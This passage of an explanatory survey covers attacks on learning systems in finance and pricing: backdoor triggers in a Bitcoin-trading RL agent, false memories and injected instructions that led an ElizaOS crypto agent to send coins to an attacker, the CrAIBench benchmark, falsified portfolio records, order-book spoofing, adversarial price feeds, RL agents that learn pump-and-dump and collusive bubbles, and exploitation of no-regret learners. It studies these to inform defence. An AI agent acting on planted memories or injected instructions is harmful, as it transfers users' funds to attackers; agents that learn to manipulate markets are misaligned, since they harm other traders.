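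One of the six tests used an agent that traded Bitcoin on daily prices and volumes. The trigger was an extra yes-or-no input, and the target action was to bet everything on a fall in the price. The attack success rate, which is the probability that the agent chose this action when the trigger was on, reached 100 percent in all three training runs, although the attacker altered at most 0.005 percent of the observations. Without the trigger, the agent earned about as much as a clean one, with wide variation between runs. A version of TrojDRL, an older and simpler attack, reached 97.5 percent on the same task.

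The test is a poor guide to real markets for two reasons. First, the attacker directly controlled the training process, and someone with that much access to a fund has easier ways to steal from it. Second, the trigger was an input that no real price feed contains. Rathbun and colleagues chose it because a change to the price itself might have made selling the right decision. They also note that the agent could reverse the trade the next day, which limits the loss to one day's price move.

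Other work relaxes some of these assumptions. *BACKDOORL* (2021) used an opponent's actions as the trigger in competitive games, which suggests that a pattern of orders could serve as the trigger in a market. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, 2025) removed the need for unusually large rewards, which a careful firm might notice, by changing which actions the training record credits with good results. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2026), the attacker has no access to the rewards and supplies one of the other players that the victim trains against. Corrupting 3 percent of the data gave a peak success rate above 90 percent and cut the victim's rewards by 80 percent. A fund that trains its agent alongside other people's trading bots in a simulator would be exposed to this kind of attack, but no one seems to have published a test of it in a market.

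*Trading Devil RL* (Mengara, 2024), a preprint, describes a backdoor attack "via Stock market", but the experiments in its January 2025 version tested seven speech models. They used TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 630 people reading sentences aloud. The preprint sets out equations for interest rates, order execution and high-frequency trading, which helped to generate the trigger, along with some equations from fluid dynamics. The reported success rate was 100 percent for every model, where success meant putting a sound clip in the wrong category. The experiments included no trading agent, market prices, or profit or loss, so they are not evidence about trading. The Bitcoin test therefore remains the main financial experiment on triggers in reinforcement learners.

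### How a false memory takes effect

Planting a false memory takes much less access than changing a model's weights. Suppose a customer asks an agent to summarise an article about a small battery maker. The page includes a line, invisible to human readers, about a large supply contract that doesn't exist. The agent mentions the contract in its session notes, which its software saves without a link to the page.

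Three weeks later, the customer asks the agent to rebalance a portfolio of energy shares. The software searches the memory for entries related to the request, finds the note and adds it to the model's input. Nothing in that input shows that the contract came from a stranger's web page, so the model treats the contract as a fact it has already established and buys the shares.

A planted entry can affect the agent only if the search step retrieves it. The software usually converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the request. A planted entry therefore has to resemble requests that the customer will make later. Document stores work the same way, except that the entries are files, such as a firm's research reports, and many agents may share them. One attack on such stores, AgentPoison, tunes a trigger so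 that requests containing it retrieve the malicious entries.

False memories can also be about the customer. Microsoft (2026) warns that an assistant may treat planted instructions and "facts" as the user's own preferences, and some companies have already used this to promote themselves. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies false memories about users that enter through a document, web page or code repository and stay dormant until a later conversation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four routes by which text enters an agent's memory and nine design weaknesses that leave those routes open. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, such attacks have worked in demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. That article draws on a threat model from Forcepoint, which sells security software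 and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

### False memories in agents that hold crypto wallets

The most direct financial experiments concern ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million in early 2025. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an X account.

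The researchers first tried ordinary input manipulation. In a reply on X, they asked the agent to send 0.001 ether, worth a few dollars, to another account, and it did. This worked both on a test network, where the coins have no value, and with real money. They then marked text from X as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, which stopped the attack.

The memory attack got past that defence. On Discord, a chat service, the attacker sent a message that contained an invented record of earlier conversations and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. Later, a different user asked the agent on X to transfer some coins. ElizaOS kept one memory for all its users and services, so the agent retrieved the invented record and sent the coins to the attacker's address. That user had made a normal request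 and had never seen the Discord message. This transfer took place on a test network, and so did another in which the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's database. Real money moved only in the simpler attack on X.

To measure how often such attacks work, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench. Its main part has 135 tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The malicious text arrived in outside data, such as a file the agent opened, in one set of runs and as a memory of past plans and actions in the other.

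False memories worked better than attacks through outside data against every model. Attacks through outside data almost never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, while false memories succeeded 55.1 percent of the time against the most advanced model in the test. Telling the agent to ask the user before any payment helped much less against false memories than against outside data. One reason is that a false memory can record that the user has already approved the payment, so the agent does not ask.

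The 55.1 percent is not the chance that a planted web page will empty a wallet. CrAIBench puts the false memory straight into the text the model reads, so it skips two steps that a real attack has to get through:

chance of success = chance of storage × chance of retrieval × chance that the agent acts on it

If an agent stored half of all planted items, and the right request later brought up one in five of those, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.551, or about 5.5 percent. The first two figures are invented because the benchmark doesn't measure them. An attacker who reaches thousands of agents with one page could still profit at that rate, since nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models in the test resisted both kinds of attack better, so current ones may do better still.

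### False trades in a portfolio record

Share-trading agents also rely on stored records of what they own. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) added false trades to these records at intervals, so that an agent would act as if it had sold some shares and bought others. They replayed one October's prices for about 100 large American technology and other companies, giving the agent $5,000 to start with and ignoring trading costs.

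An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.81 percent with clean files and 1.88 percent with false ones. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps gained 0.99 percent with clean files and lost 0.17 percent with false ones. Both held the wrong shares and missed part of the market's rise, which an owner could easily mistake for a mediocre month. One month of prices is too little to establish the size of the effect. The attacker also needed permission to write to the agent's files. Checking the broker's records would expose a false trade, but there is no official record for checking a false belief about a company's prospects.

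In a related test, Yan and colleagues falsified the holdings each agent saw whenever it checked, but left the files unchanged. The fixed-sequence agent kept seeing shares it didn't have, sold them repeatedly, and lost about 61 percent as prices rose. The other agent always saw that it held none of one stock and kept buying more. Its return rose from 7.81 to 9.83 percent because the stock happened to go up that month. An owner who looked only at profit would have thought the agent had improved.

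## False orders and the traders who learn from them

Anyone with a trading account can put false information into an order book, but not into an agent's portfolio files. A trader can post a large order and cancel it before it fills, and until it is cancelled it looks exactly like a genuine order. Spoofing means placing such orders to mislead others about supply or demand, and it works only because other traders learn from the book.

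### How a false order makes money

Many trading agents summarise the book in one number:

order imbalance = (buy volume − sell volume) / total volume

With 1,000 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0. A false buy order for 3,000 shares raises it to (4,000 − 1,000)/5,000, or 0.6.

An agent trained on honest data has learned that prices tend to rise when buy orders outweigh sell orders, so it buys when the imbalance is 0.6. Suppose the spoofer already holds 1,000 shares bought at $50.00 and has posted a genuine order to sell them at $50.05. The agent buys them, the spoofer earns $50 and cancels the false order, and the price drifts back.

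A large seller may arrive first and fill the false order. If the spoofer has to buy 3,000 shares and the price then drops 5 cents, the loss is $150. On these figures, spoofing is profitable if the false order fills less than a quarter of the time. Spoofers therefore place false orders just behind the best price, where genuine orders fill first.

This is input manipulation, but the price did rise briefly after the imbalance appeared, so later retraining on that day's records may reinforce the agent's rule.

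In 2015, U.S. prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao over orders worth about $200 million. He allegedly replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, 2021). Gu, Wang and colleagues put his profit at $40 million in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*. The orders came before the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, although later analysis casts doubt on whether they caused it. U.S. law has banned spoofing since 2010, but intent is hard to prove. Wang, Hoang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95 percent of limit orders (orders with a price limit) on the Nasdaq exchange, half of them in under a second.

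### A trader that learns from the book

Wang and colleagues built a simulated market to measure how spoofing affects traders who learn. Either 28 or 65 ordinary traders buy and sell one stock, whose true value fluctuates around a long-run average. Each trader gets an imprecise reading of the true value and has private reasons to want more or fewer shares.

Some of them ignore the book. These "zero-intelligence" traders start from their own estimate of the share's value and ask for a random profit margin on top, so a false order can't change the prices they choose. The others, called heuristic belief learners, use recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid at price P will fill:

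f(P) = (TBL + AL) / (TBL + AL + RBG)

TBL is the number of bids at P or lower that filled, and AL is the number of sell orders at P or lower. The learner treats both as evidence that a bid at P would succeed. RBG is the number of bids at P or higher that failed, which the learner treats as evidence against. It then chooses the price that maximises its expected gain, (its own value for the share − P) × f(P). Sellers use a mirror-image formula.

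Gu and colleagues explain that the learner counts an unfilled buy order as a failed bid, so a large false order makes every bid at its price or lower look very unlikely to succeed. Orders that have waited only briefly count as a fraction of a failure. Suppose a learner values a share at $10.10, the best bid is $10.00, and a spoofer posts 200 units at $9.99. If the false order has waited a tenth of the required time, each unit counts as a tenth of a failure, and the order adds 20 failures.

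| Learner's bid | Gain if filled | Chance before | Expected gain before | Chance after | Expected gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.95 | 15 cents | 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6 | 9 cents | 6/(6 + 24) = 0.2 | 3 cents |
| $10.00 | 10 cents | 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 | 8 cents | 0.8 | 8 cents |

The learner would have bid $9.95, but it now bids and pays $10.00 to get ahead of a buyer who doesn't exist. The error doesn't last, because the learner stores only the orders around the last few trades.

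### What spoofing costs the market

The simulated spoofer keeps an order for 200 units one price step below the best bid and moves it whenever that bid changes. The smaller market normally has about 12 units on each side of the book, so the spoofer's order raises the order imbalance from 0 to about 0.9. Wang and colleagues assume that the spoofer reacts instantly, so the false order never fills.

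They first added the spoofer while holding everyone's strategy fixed. Prices rose in every setting, and more in the smaller market. Where learners were the majority, the rise tended to reinforce itself, because each learner's higher bids seemed to confirm the others' beliefs. In the market of 28, the learners together gained 184 fewer units on average, and the zero-intelligence traders gained 19 more, mainly by selling to learners who overpaid.

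Real traders would change strategy after losing money. Wang and colleagues therefore let each trader choose among seven zero-intelligence strategies and four learning ones, simulated many combinations thousands of times, and looked for Nash equilibria, mixes in which nobody could gain by switching. The search is approximate, and some settings have several equilibria.

The table shows three of the paper's 18 settings. Gains are the ordinary traders' total, as a percentage of the most they could obtain from trading. "Shocks" are changes in the true value, and "noise" is the error in each trader's reading of it.

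| Setting | Gains if nobody can learn | Gains with learning allowed | Gains with learning and a spoofer | Share of learners, without and with the spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders, small shocks, little noise | 92.1 | 99.0–99.2 | 98.3 | 88–98%, then 78% |
| 65 traders, large shocks, medium noise | 93.0 | 96.8–97.4 | 92.1 | 32–37%, then 0% |
| 65 traders, small shocks, much noise | 99.2–99.5 | 98.7 | 98.9–99.0 | 94%, then 74–80% |

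The first row shows the typical case. Learning from the order book adds about seven points because the book combines what many traders know. It also makes prices track the true value more closely. Spoofing reduces the gain by less than one point, so most traders keep learning and the market remains vulnerable to spoofing.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefits of learning survive spoofing, which is true in most of their settings. But in the second row, in the only equilibrium they found with a spoofer, every trader had stopped reading the book, and the whole benefit of learning was gone. The spoofer did far more damage there by making the book not worth reading than it did in the first row by misleading readers. In the third row, learning did not help even without a spoofer.

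Spoofing added little to the spoofer's own profits. In a separate test, the spoofer bought one share cheaply, waited, and sold it when the price was high. Its average profit rose from 201.8 units without spoofing to 206.1 with it in the smaller market, and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. Gu and colleagues later showed that a spoofer can do much better by asking a higher price for the shares it really wants to sell. The simple version sold so cheaply that learners in liquid markets, where many genuine orders are close to the current price, gained from its presence.

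### Remedies and their costs

An exchange could hide the best few prices on each side of the book. A spoofer would have to place false orders further from the best prices, where they mislead less, and couldn't see how many genuine orders were ahead of them. Hiding prices also takes information away from traders who learn from the book. Wang and colleagues tested the idea in three settings with 64 ordinary traders and a spoofer who could choose whether to spoof.

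With small shocks and much noise, hiding one price level stopped the spoofing entirely. The ordinary traders' gains averaged about 42,200 with a full book and no spoofing, 41,800 with a full book and spoofing, and 41,950 with one level hidden. Hiding the level therefore recovered only about a third of what they had lost to spoofing, and the margins of error of the last two figures overlap slightly. Total gains, including the spoofer's profit, were almost identical in those two cases, so hiding the level mostly moved money from the spoofer back to the other traders.

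When shocks were large, hiding prices made things worse. Old orders were out of date by the time learners saw them, and with four levels hidden, no trader learned from the order book. Wang and colleagues also tried a spoofer that sent small test orders to discover the hidden prices. The spoofer needed many attempts to earn more than its ordinary profit, and some of its test orders filled at a loss.

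Traders can also protect themselves without the exchange's help by ignoring orders at the second-best price, where spoofers usually place false orders. Honest learners lose little by doing this, since most of the useful information is in the best bid and offer. In one setting where everyone learned from the last five trades, spoofing cut average gains from about 42,100 to 41,690, and ignoring that price level brought them back to 42,100. A spoofer could respond by moving the false order deeper into the book, but in the tests this had less effect on prices. Moving it up to the best price would put it among the first orders to fill.

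Another change to the learning rule shifts each chosen price by a small random amount to make a trade more likely. This raised learners' profits with or without a spoofer but did not make them harder to fool. Learners who combined the two changes earned more, and spoofing barely affected them.

Gu and colleagues studied a third defence, a market maker who continually offers to buy and sell near the share's estimated value. Its low-priced sell orders increase AL in the belief formula, so learners believe a modest bid can still succeed. They also undercut the spoofer's own sell order. The spoofer's most profitable asking price was 140 price steps above the estimated value in the least liquid market and 10 in the most liquid. Small, rarely traded shares are therefore the most exposed, and market makers have the least reason to serve them. Faster spoofers also earned more. One that updated its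 orders about every 50 time steps earned 13 to 35 percent more than one that did so about every 167, partly because fewer of its false orders filled.

### Attacks on the data feed of a trading network

Other researchers attacked neural networks that take prices as input. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who sits between the broker and the trading agent, or who is the broker, and can change the prices the agent receives without affecting the market itself.

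The attacker can't tailor a change to each price, because the next price arrives before the calculation finishes. Nehemya and colleagues therefore computed one fixed pattern in advance and added it to whatever came through. In their notation, x is 25 minutes of price data, f is the network and y is the forecast the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a pattern v that makes

f(x + v) = y

for as many x as possible, while keeping v small enough to pass for ordinary price movement.

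They calculated the pattern from 120 samples taken over three days in January 2018, then tested it on data from the following six weeks. The targets were three networks that forecast whether an American share would rise or fall over the next five minutes and were right about two-thirds of the time. The pattern misled the networks on the later data, even when the attacker had no knowledge of the target network and used a substitute network instead.

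In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, Faghan and colleagues (2020) similarly attacked trained reinforcement learning agents by altering what the agents observed as they traded.

Anyone who controls a victim's data feed has simpler ways to profit, so this attack matters in practice only if an attacker could produce the same patterns by trading. That is much harder, because a trader can't rewrite the price from ten minutes ago and has to move the real price while everyone else reacts. Suppose that holding a share slightly off its natural price costs $30 a minute in losing trades, or $750 for 25 minutes. If the misled agent then buys 500 shares from the attacker at 10 cents too much, the attacker gets back $50. The attacker would need at least 15 such victims to break even, which is conceivable only if many agents use similar models.

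Nehemya and colleagues describe one earlier attack that did use orders, in which the attacker searched for orders that would mislead the target by changing the book. They judge that it would work only for thinly traded shares, because in a busy market the book can change completely before the attacker has finished.

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) describes a more realistic attack. The adversary had no access to the victim's model or data and learned to trade against the victim in a simulated market. It reduced a baseline agent's profits by 139 percent, turning them into losses, and reduced the profits of an industrial partner's trading software by 85.5 percent. These figures measure harm to the victim, not profit for the attacker. No one appears to have shown publicly that such an attack makes money in a live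 market. Spoofing remains the more plausible threat because the misleading orders cost nothing unless they fill.

### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

If misleading other traders is profitable, a reinforcement learning agent may itself learn to manipulate the market, even if nobody intended it to.

Many experiments on whether algorithms learn to manipulate markets give the algorithm part of the strategy in advance. The spoofer trained by Gu and colleagues, for example, only had to learn what price to ask for its own shares, because the researchers had already built the false order into its strategy. Other studies left more for the algorithm to learn. Gu and colleagues cite work by Shearer and colleagues (2023) in which agents whose only goal was to maximise profit learned to distort a financial benchmark, and work by Cartea and colleagues (2023) on how market-making algorithms can start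 spoofing unintentionally.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave a reinforcement learner a simulated market with a known loophole, in which large trades move the price only slightly more than small ones. Suppose buying one share raises the price by 1 cent. Buying 20 shares one at a time raises it by 20 cents, at an average cost of 9.5 cents above the starting price. Selling all 20 at once lowers it by 20^0.1, or about 1.35 cents. The trader therefore sells near the highest price and makes up to $2.10, minus the extra cost of selling in a hurry.

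The learner was given no information about this rule. After 500 practice rounds of 21 steps each, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything at the last one, which is a pump-and-dump. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that was given the form of the rule and estimated its parameters from data. The learner did better than this method when prices were moderately volatile but worse when they were calm.

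These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the reward formula, as written, gives the agent credit for each purchase, and the agent had to end with no shares, which forced the final sale. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that reversing one sign in the formula makes the agent sell first instead. Some of the buy-then-sell pattern therefore came from the formula rather than from anything the agent discovered about prices, although it did learn to trade in smaller amounts. Second, at the highest volatility, which the researchers took from real Microsoft share data, neither the agent nor the best strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit in 1,000 tests, because ordinary price movements were so much larger than the gain.

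### Speculators who exploit trend-followers

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) is the most developed work on unprompted manipulation. It simulated several speculators, each a simple reinforcement learner with private information about a share's value. Competing speculators trade heavily on their information and so reduce one another's profits. The simulated speculators learned to trade less heavily without communicating, and they earned more than they would have under competition.

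*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways trading algorithms learned to avoid heavy trading. When the market had little noise, they learned that heavy trading by one of them would push the price past a threshold and set off heavy trading by the rest, making it unprofitable. When noise was high, they got a few bad results from heavy trading, often by chance, and stopped trying it. Goldstein calls the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less informative and shares harder to trade. At medium noise levels, neither happened.

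The follow-up study let the algorithms plan for how today's trades affect tomorrow's opportunities. It also added trend-followers, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $102. The algorithms buy together and push the price to $105. The trend-followers respond to the rise by buying, and the algorithms sell to them as the price falls back to $102. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news.

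This is harder to sustain than holding back. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, names two obstacles. Once a large bubble exists, each speculator gains by selling before the others. And if one speculator stops cooperating early, no large bubble forms and the others have little means of punishing it. The planning algorithms overcame both obstacles with layered versions of the threshold rule, again without communicating. They settled on creating bubbles when trend-following was strong. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) supports part of this with a proof that learning agents can amplify the trades of trend-followers on an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula.

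Goldstein argues that such simulations apply well to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a person in a laboratory, doesn't know it is in an experiment. That argument covers the speculators but not the other traders in the simulation. Real trend-followers who kept losing money might stop following trends, as some traders in the spoofing model stopped reading the order book. How much real speculators could earn this way is unknown.

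This kind of bad data is difficult for a trend-following learning agent to filter out, because these speculators fill all their orders and so don't leave the trail of cancelled orders that a spoofer does. The prices the agent learns from are also real.

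## Buyers and rivals who mislead pricing and bidding algorithms

Customers who refuse to buy in the hope of a discount can make a pricing algorithm charge less, as in the earlier headphone example. Like the speculators' trades in the previous section, their refusals are real, so an audit of the sales records would find nothing false.

### A buyer who refuses on purpose

Suppose a seller charges $6 for ten rounds and $10 for the next ten, then spends another 980 rounds charging whichever price earned more. The only customer is a repeat buyer who values the good at $12.

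| | Buyer always buys | Buyer refuses at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial revenue at $6 | $60 | $60 |
| Trial revenue at $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Price the seller keeps | $10 | $6 |
| Seller's later revenue | $9,800 | $5,880 |

The buyer forgoes a gain of $2 with each refusal, or $20 over the trial. The lower price then saves the buyer $4 a round, or $3,920 in total. Five refusals would have been enough, because five sales at $10 bring in only $50.

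The trick fails when there are many small buyers. If a thousand of them face the same price, the seller keeps it at $10 unless more than 400 refuse, so one buyer who refuses loses $20 and changes nothing. Anonymity also helps the seller, because a seller who can't recognise returning customers can't set personal prices, and a refusal then affects only the price everyone shares. Anonymity gives little protection against a single buyer who makes most of the purchases. Impatient buyers also have less reason to refuse, since the loss comes before the gain. In this example, refusing is not worthwhile if the buyer values each round's gain at less than about 90 percent of the previous round's.

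Online advertising often has the conditions that make the trick work. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, note that many auctions on ad exchanges have only one bidder, who may want thousands of ad slots a day. With no competing bids, the price depends entirely on the reserve, the minimum the seller will accept. They cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky that found that strategic bidding in real search-ad auctions reduced the seller's revenue.

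### Why low regret does not prevent exploitation

Designers usually judge such algorithms by their regret:

regret = revenue from the best single price in hindsight − revenue the algorithm earned

A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. In the example, the seller earns $9,960 from the honest buyer and would have earned $10,000 by charging $10 throughout, so regret is $40. With the strategic buyer, the seller earns $5,940. Because this buyer refused $10 every time, the best price in hindsight is $6, which would have earned $6,000. Regret is therefore only $60, although the seller earns over $4,000 less than it did from the honest buyer.

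Regret doesn't include the loss because it is calculated as if the buyer's refusals reflected fixed demand. Amin and colleagues write that the no-regret guarantee "seems fairly useless" here, and point out that an algorithm with lower regret drops to the false price faster. They propose strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best price would have earned from an honest buyer. In the example, strategic regret is $4,060.

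Their simplest remedy starts at the highest possible price, multiplies it by a number β slightly below 1 after each refusal, and leaves it alone after each purchase. Refusing a price p costs a buyer with value v the gain v − p now, and lowers later prices by (1 − β)p. The buyer therefore accepts, at the latest, once

v − p > (1 − β) × p × H

H is the buyer's horizon, the number of rounds that count after discounting. A buyer who values each round's gain at 95 percent of the previous one has a horizon of 20. For 10,000 rounds, Amin and colleagues' choice of β cuts the price by about 1 percent per refusal. This buyer accepts by the time the price falls to roughly 83 percent of v, while a buyer with a horizon of 1,000 might hold out until it falls to 9 percent of v.

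If the buyer's value varies from round to round, a second algorithm alternates between testing prices and using the best one, in longer and longer phases. It tests long enough that an impatient buyer would lose more by lying than they would later save from the lower price.

No pricing algorithm is guaranteed to do well against a fully patient buyer. With prices scaled from 0 to 1, Amin and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is some buyer against whom strategic regret is at least H/12. The proof turns the whole sequence into a single sale by picking one of its rounds at random, with earlier rounds more likely if the buyer is impatient. The buyer already plays the full sequence as well as possible, so they can't gain by misreporting v in this single sale. But no single sale in which misreporting doesn't help the buyer can earn within a tenth of v from every possible buyer. When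 the buyer doesn't discount at all, H equals the number of rounds, so the loss never shrinks as a share of revenue. The seller could still learn the buyer's true value, for instance by charging random prices, but any attempt to use it would give the buyer a reason to lie.

### Sellers who exploit learning bidders

Advertisers' bidding software learns too, and a seller can take advantage of it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of Microsoft's Bing search engine in which most advertisers bid much as no-regret learners would. Many standard no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", which means they almost never choose an action whose total reward so far is well below the best action's.

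In Braverman and colleagues' example, the item is worth 25 cents to the bidder in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the other quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 25 cents a round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds. Instead, the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds whenever the bidder bids $1, then charges $1 for it.

The algorithm keeps a separate tally for each value. When the item is worth 50 cents, bidding $1 gains 50 cents a round in the first half and loses 50 cents a round in the second, so the tally stays above zero until the end and the bidder keeps overpaying. When the item is worth 25 cents, the tally falls to zero at round 800. The seller earns $200 by selling in every round from 601 to 800, and another $200 by selling in about half of the remaining 400. The total is $400, a third more than the best fixed price earns.

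The bidder's regret is still low. When it values the item at 50 cents, it ends with no net gain, which is no worse than never having bid. The seller can collect almost the item's full value to the bidder, about $600 here, by offering more bid options and timing the free and expensive periods for each.

An auction that gives the item away and then overcharges would look odd to most advertisers, and it works only if the bidder is willing to consider bidding more than the item is worth. But a seller can also exploit a bidder that never bids above the item's value. Suppose the seller accepts bids of 50 cents throughout but accepts bids of 25 cents only after the first third of the rounds. When the item is worth $1, the bidder keeps paying 50 cents, because that bid built up a lead in total profit while it was the only one that won. The seller earns $350.

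Braverman and colleagues also built a learner that avoids the trap. It compares its results with those of every fixed bid and with those of the bids it would have made if the item had been worth less to it. In the first example, the learner with a value of 50 cents would find that its 25-cent version had stopped buying at round 800 and done better. A learner with no regret of this kind has no reason to misreport its value, and the seller can earn no more from it than the revenue from the best fixed price.

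### How to play against any learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study the same question in general repeated games. They show that an opponent can earn almost the Stackelberg value, V, per round against any no-regret learner. V is the most a player can earn per round by announcing a strategy, possibly a random mix, to which the other player gives its best reply. In the proof, the opponent plays this strategy, changed slightly so that the desired reply is strictly best. Every other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with low regret can't choose those replies often.

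An opponent can do even better against a mean-based learner with three actions. In the table, adapted from an example by Deng and colleagues, each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

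V is 0 in this game. Suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first 500 rounds, the learner's tallies are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the opponent switches, Left drops below Right within about five rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but it needs 500 rounds to make up its deficit. The learner therefore plays Right almost to the end, and the opponent earns nearly 1,000 in total.

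Swap regret, a stricter measure, detects this. For each action, it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of that action with another. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained the learner almost 500. If swap regret is low, each action the learner uses must be close to the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour in the rounds when the learner used it. V is by definition the most an opponent can earn when the learner plays a best reply, so the opponent gets no more than about V.

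*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) indicates that finding the best way to exploit a learner can be hard. This gives learners limited protection, since the profitable schemes above need only one change of strategy halfway through. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) presents no-regret bidding algorithms meant to resist an auctioneer who tries to exploit them.

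### Corrupting the rewards directly

Some attackers can change the rewards an algorithm records. The standard setting is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each choice and its reward, and can alter the reward before the learner receives it.

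Suppose advertisement A earns $3 per showing on average and B earns $2, and the attacker wants the learner to show B. Each time the learner shows A, the attacker lowers the recorded reward by $1.10, so that A appears to earn $1.90. The learner soon prefers B and shows A only when it explores, which standard designs do less over time. If the learner picks at random in the first 20 rounds and with probability 20/t in each later round t, it shows A about 72 times in 10,000 rounds and about 118 times in a million. The attack costs about $79 in the first case and $130 in the second. The cost grows logarithmically, so multiplying the number of rounds by 100 adds only a fixed amount. Raising B's reward by $1.10 instead would cost about $1.1 million over a million rounds, because the attacker would have to pay in almost every round.

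The attacker in this example knows what each advertisement earns. Jun and colleagues show that an attacker without that knowledge can still succeed by keeping A's recorded average below B's by a safety margin that narrows as data accumulates. They prove that the attacker's total changes to the rewards need grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, both for this kind of learner and for UCB, a popular algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) presents a near-optimal attack on UCB and suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at random. Jun and colleagues' bound also implies that attacking a learner that explores at a constant rate would take much more manipulation, since the attacker would have to keep altering rewards at a constant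 rate.

Few outsiders can edit a firm's reward records, but some can influence them by choosing what to click. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes bots that repeatedly search for terms that trigger a competitor's advertisement but never click on it. The advertisement then appears unpopular, so the platform shows it less.

Lykouris and colleagues measure an attack by its total corruption, C, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker made to any option's reward in that round. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Ordinary algorithms can fail even when C is small, because a few false results in early trials can make them discard the best option permanently.

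Their solution runs several learners side by side. The fast ones choose most of the actions and settle on an option quickly, while the slow ones act rarely and so encounter little of the corruption. If 1,000 rounds are corrupted, a learner that acts at random in one round in 1,000 would encounter only about one of them. When a slow learner rejects an option, the faster ones must drop it too. The algorithm doesn't need to know C in advance, and its loss grows roughly in proportion to C, so an attacker who wants to do lasting damage has to keep corrupting the data. Lykouris and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this proportional growth and still learn as fast as the best ordinary algorithms on clean data. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) developed the approach further.

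*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (2026) applies similar ideas to buyers' answers. Its seller searches for the buyer's value by repeatedly halving a range of possible prices. Normally, a single false refusal at 50 cents would permanently confine the search to lower prices. This algorithm keeps offering the prices at both ends of its current range and backtracks if the buyer later accepts 50 cents. A buyer could still get past these checks by always refusing 50 cents, but would give up a profitable purchase each time. In the opening example, by contrast, the buyer had to lie only during the trial because the seller never tested $10 again.

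### Learning from a rival's behaviour

A rival can poison a reinforcement learner through its own pricing, without tampering with the learner's data or rewards. Suppose a shop's algorithm sells 100 units a week at $10, each costing the shop $6, for a profit of $400. Cutting the price to $9 would sell 160 units and earn $480 if the rival kept its price the same. If the rival matches the cut, the shop sells only 110 units and earns $330. A rival that matches every cut while the algorithm is learning teaches it to stay at $10. The rival can then stop matching, and the algorithm may not try $9 again for a long time.

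*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) describes a general version of this attack. The attacker controls another player and changes that player's normal behaviour just enough to make the attacker's preferred policy the victim's best response. The attack works on any victim that learns to respond well to the behaviour it encounters.

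Such attacks don't always exist. If cutting the price raised profit whatever the rival charged, the rival could not teach the algorithm otherwise. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. By contrast, an attacker who can set rewards without limit can always succeed.

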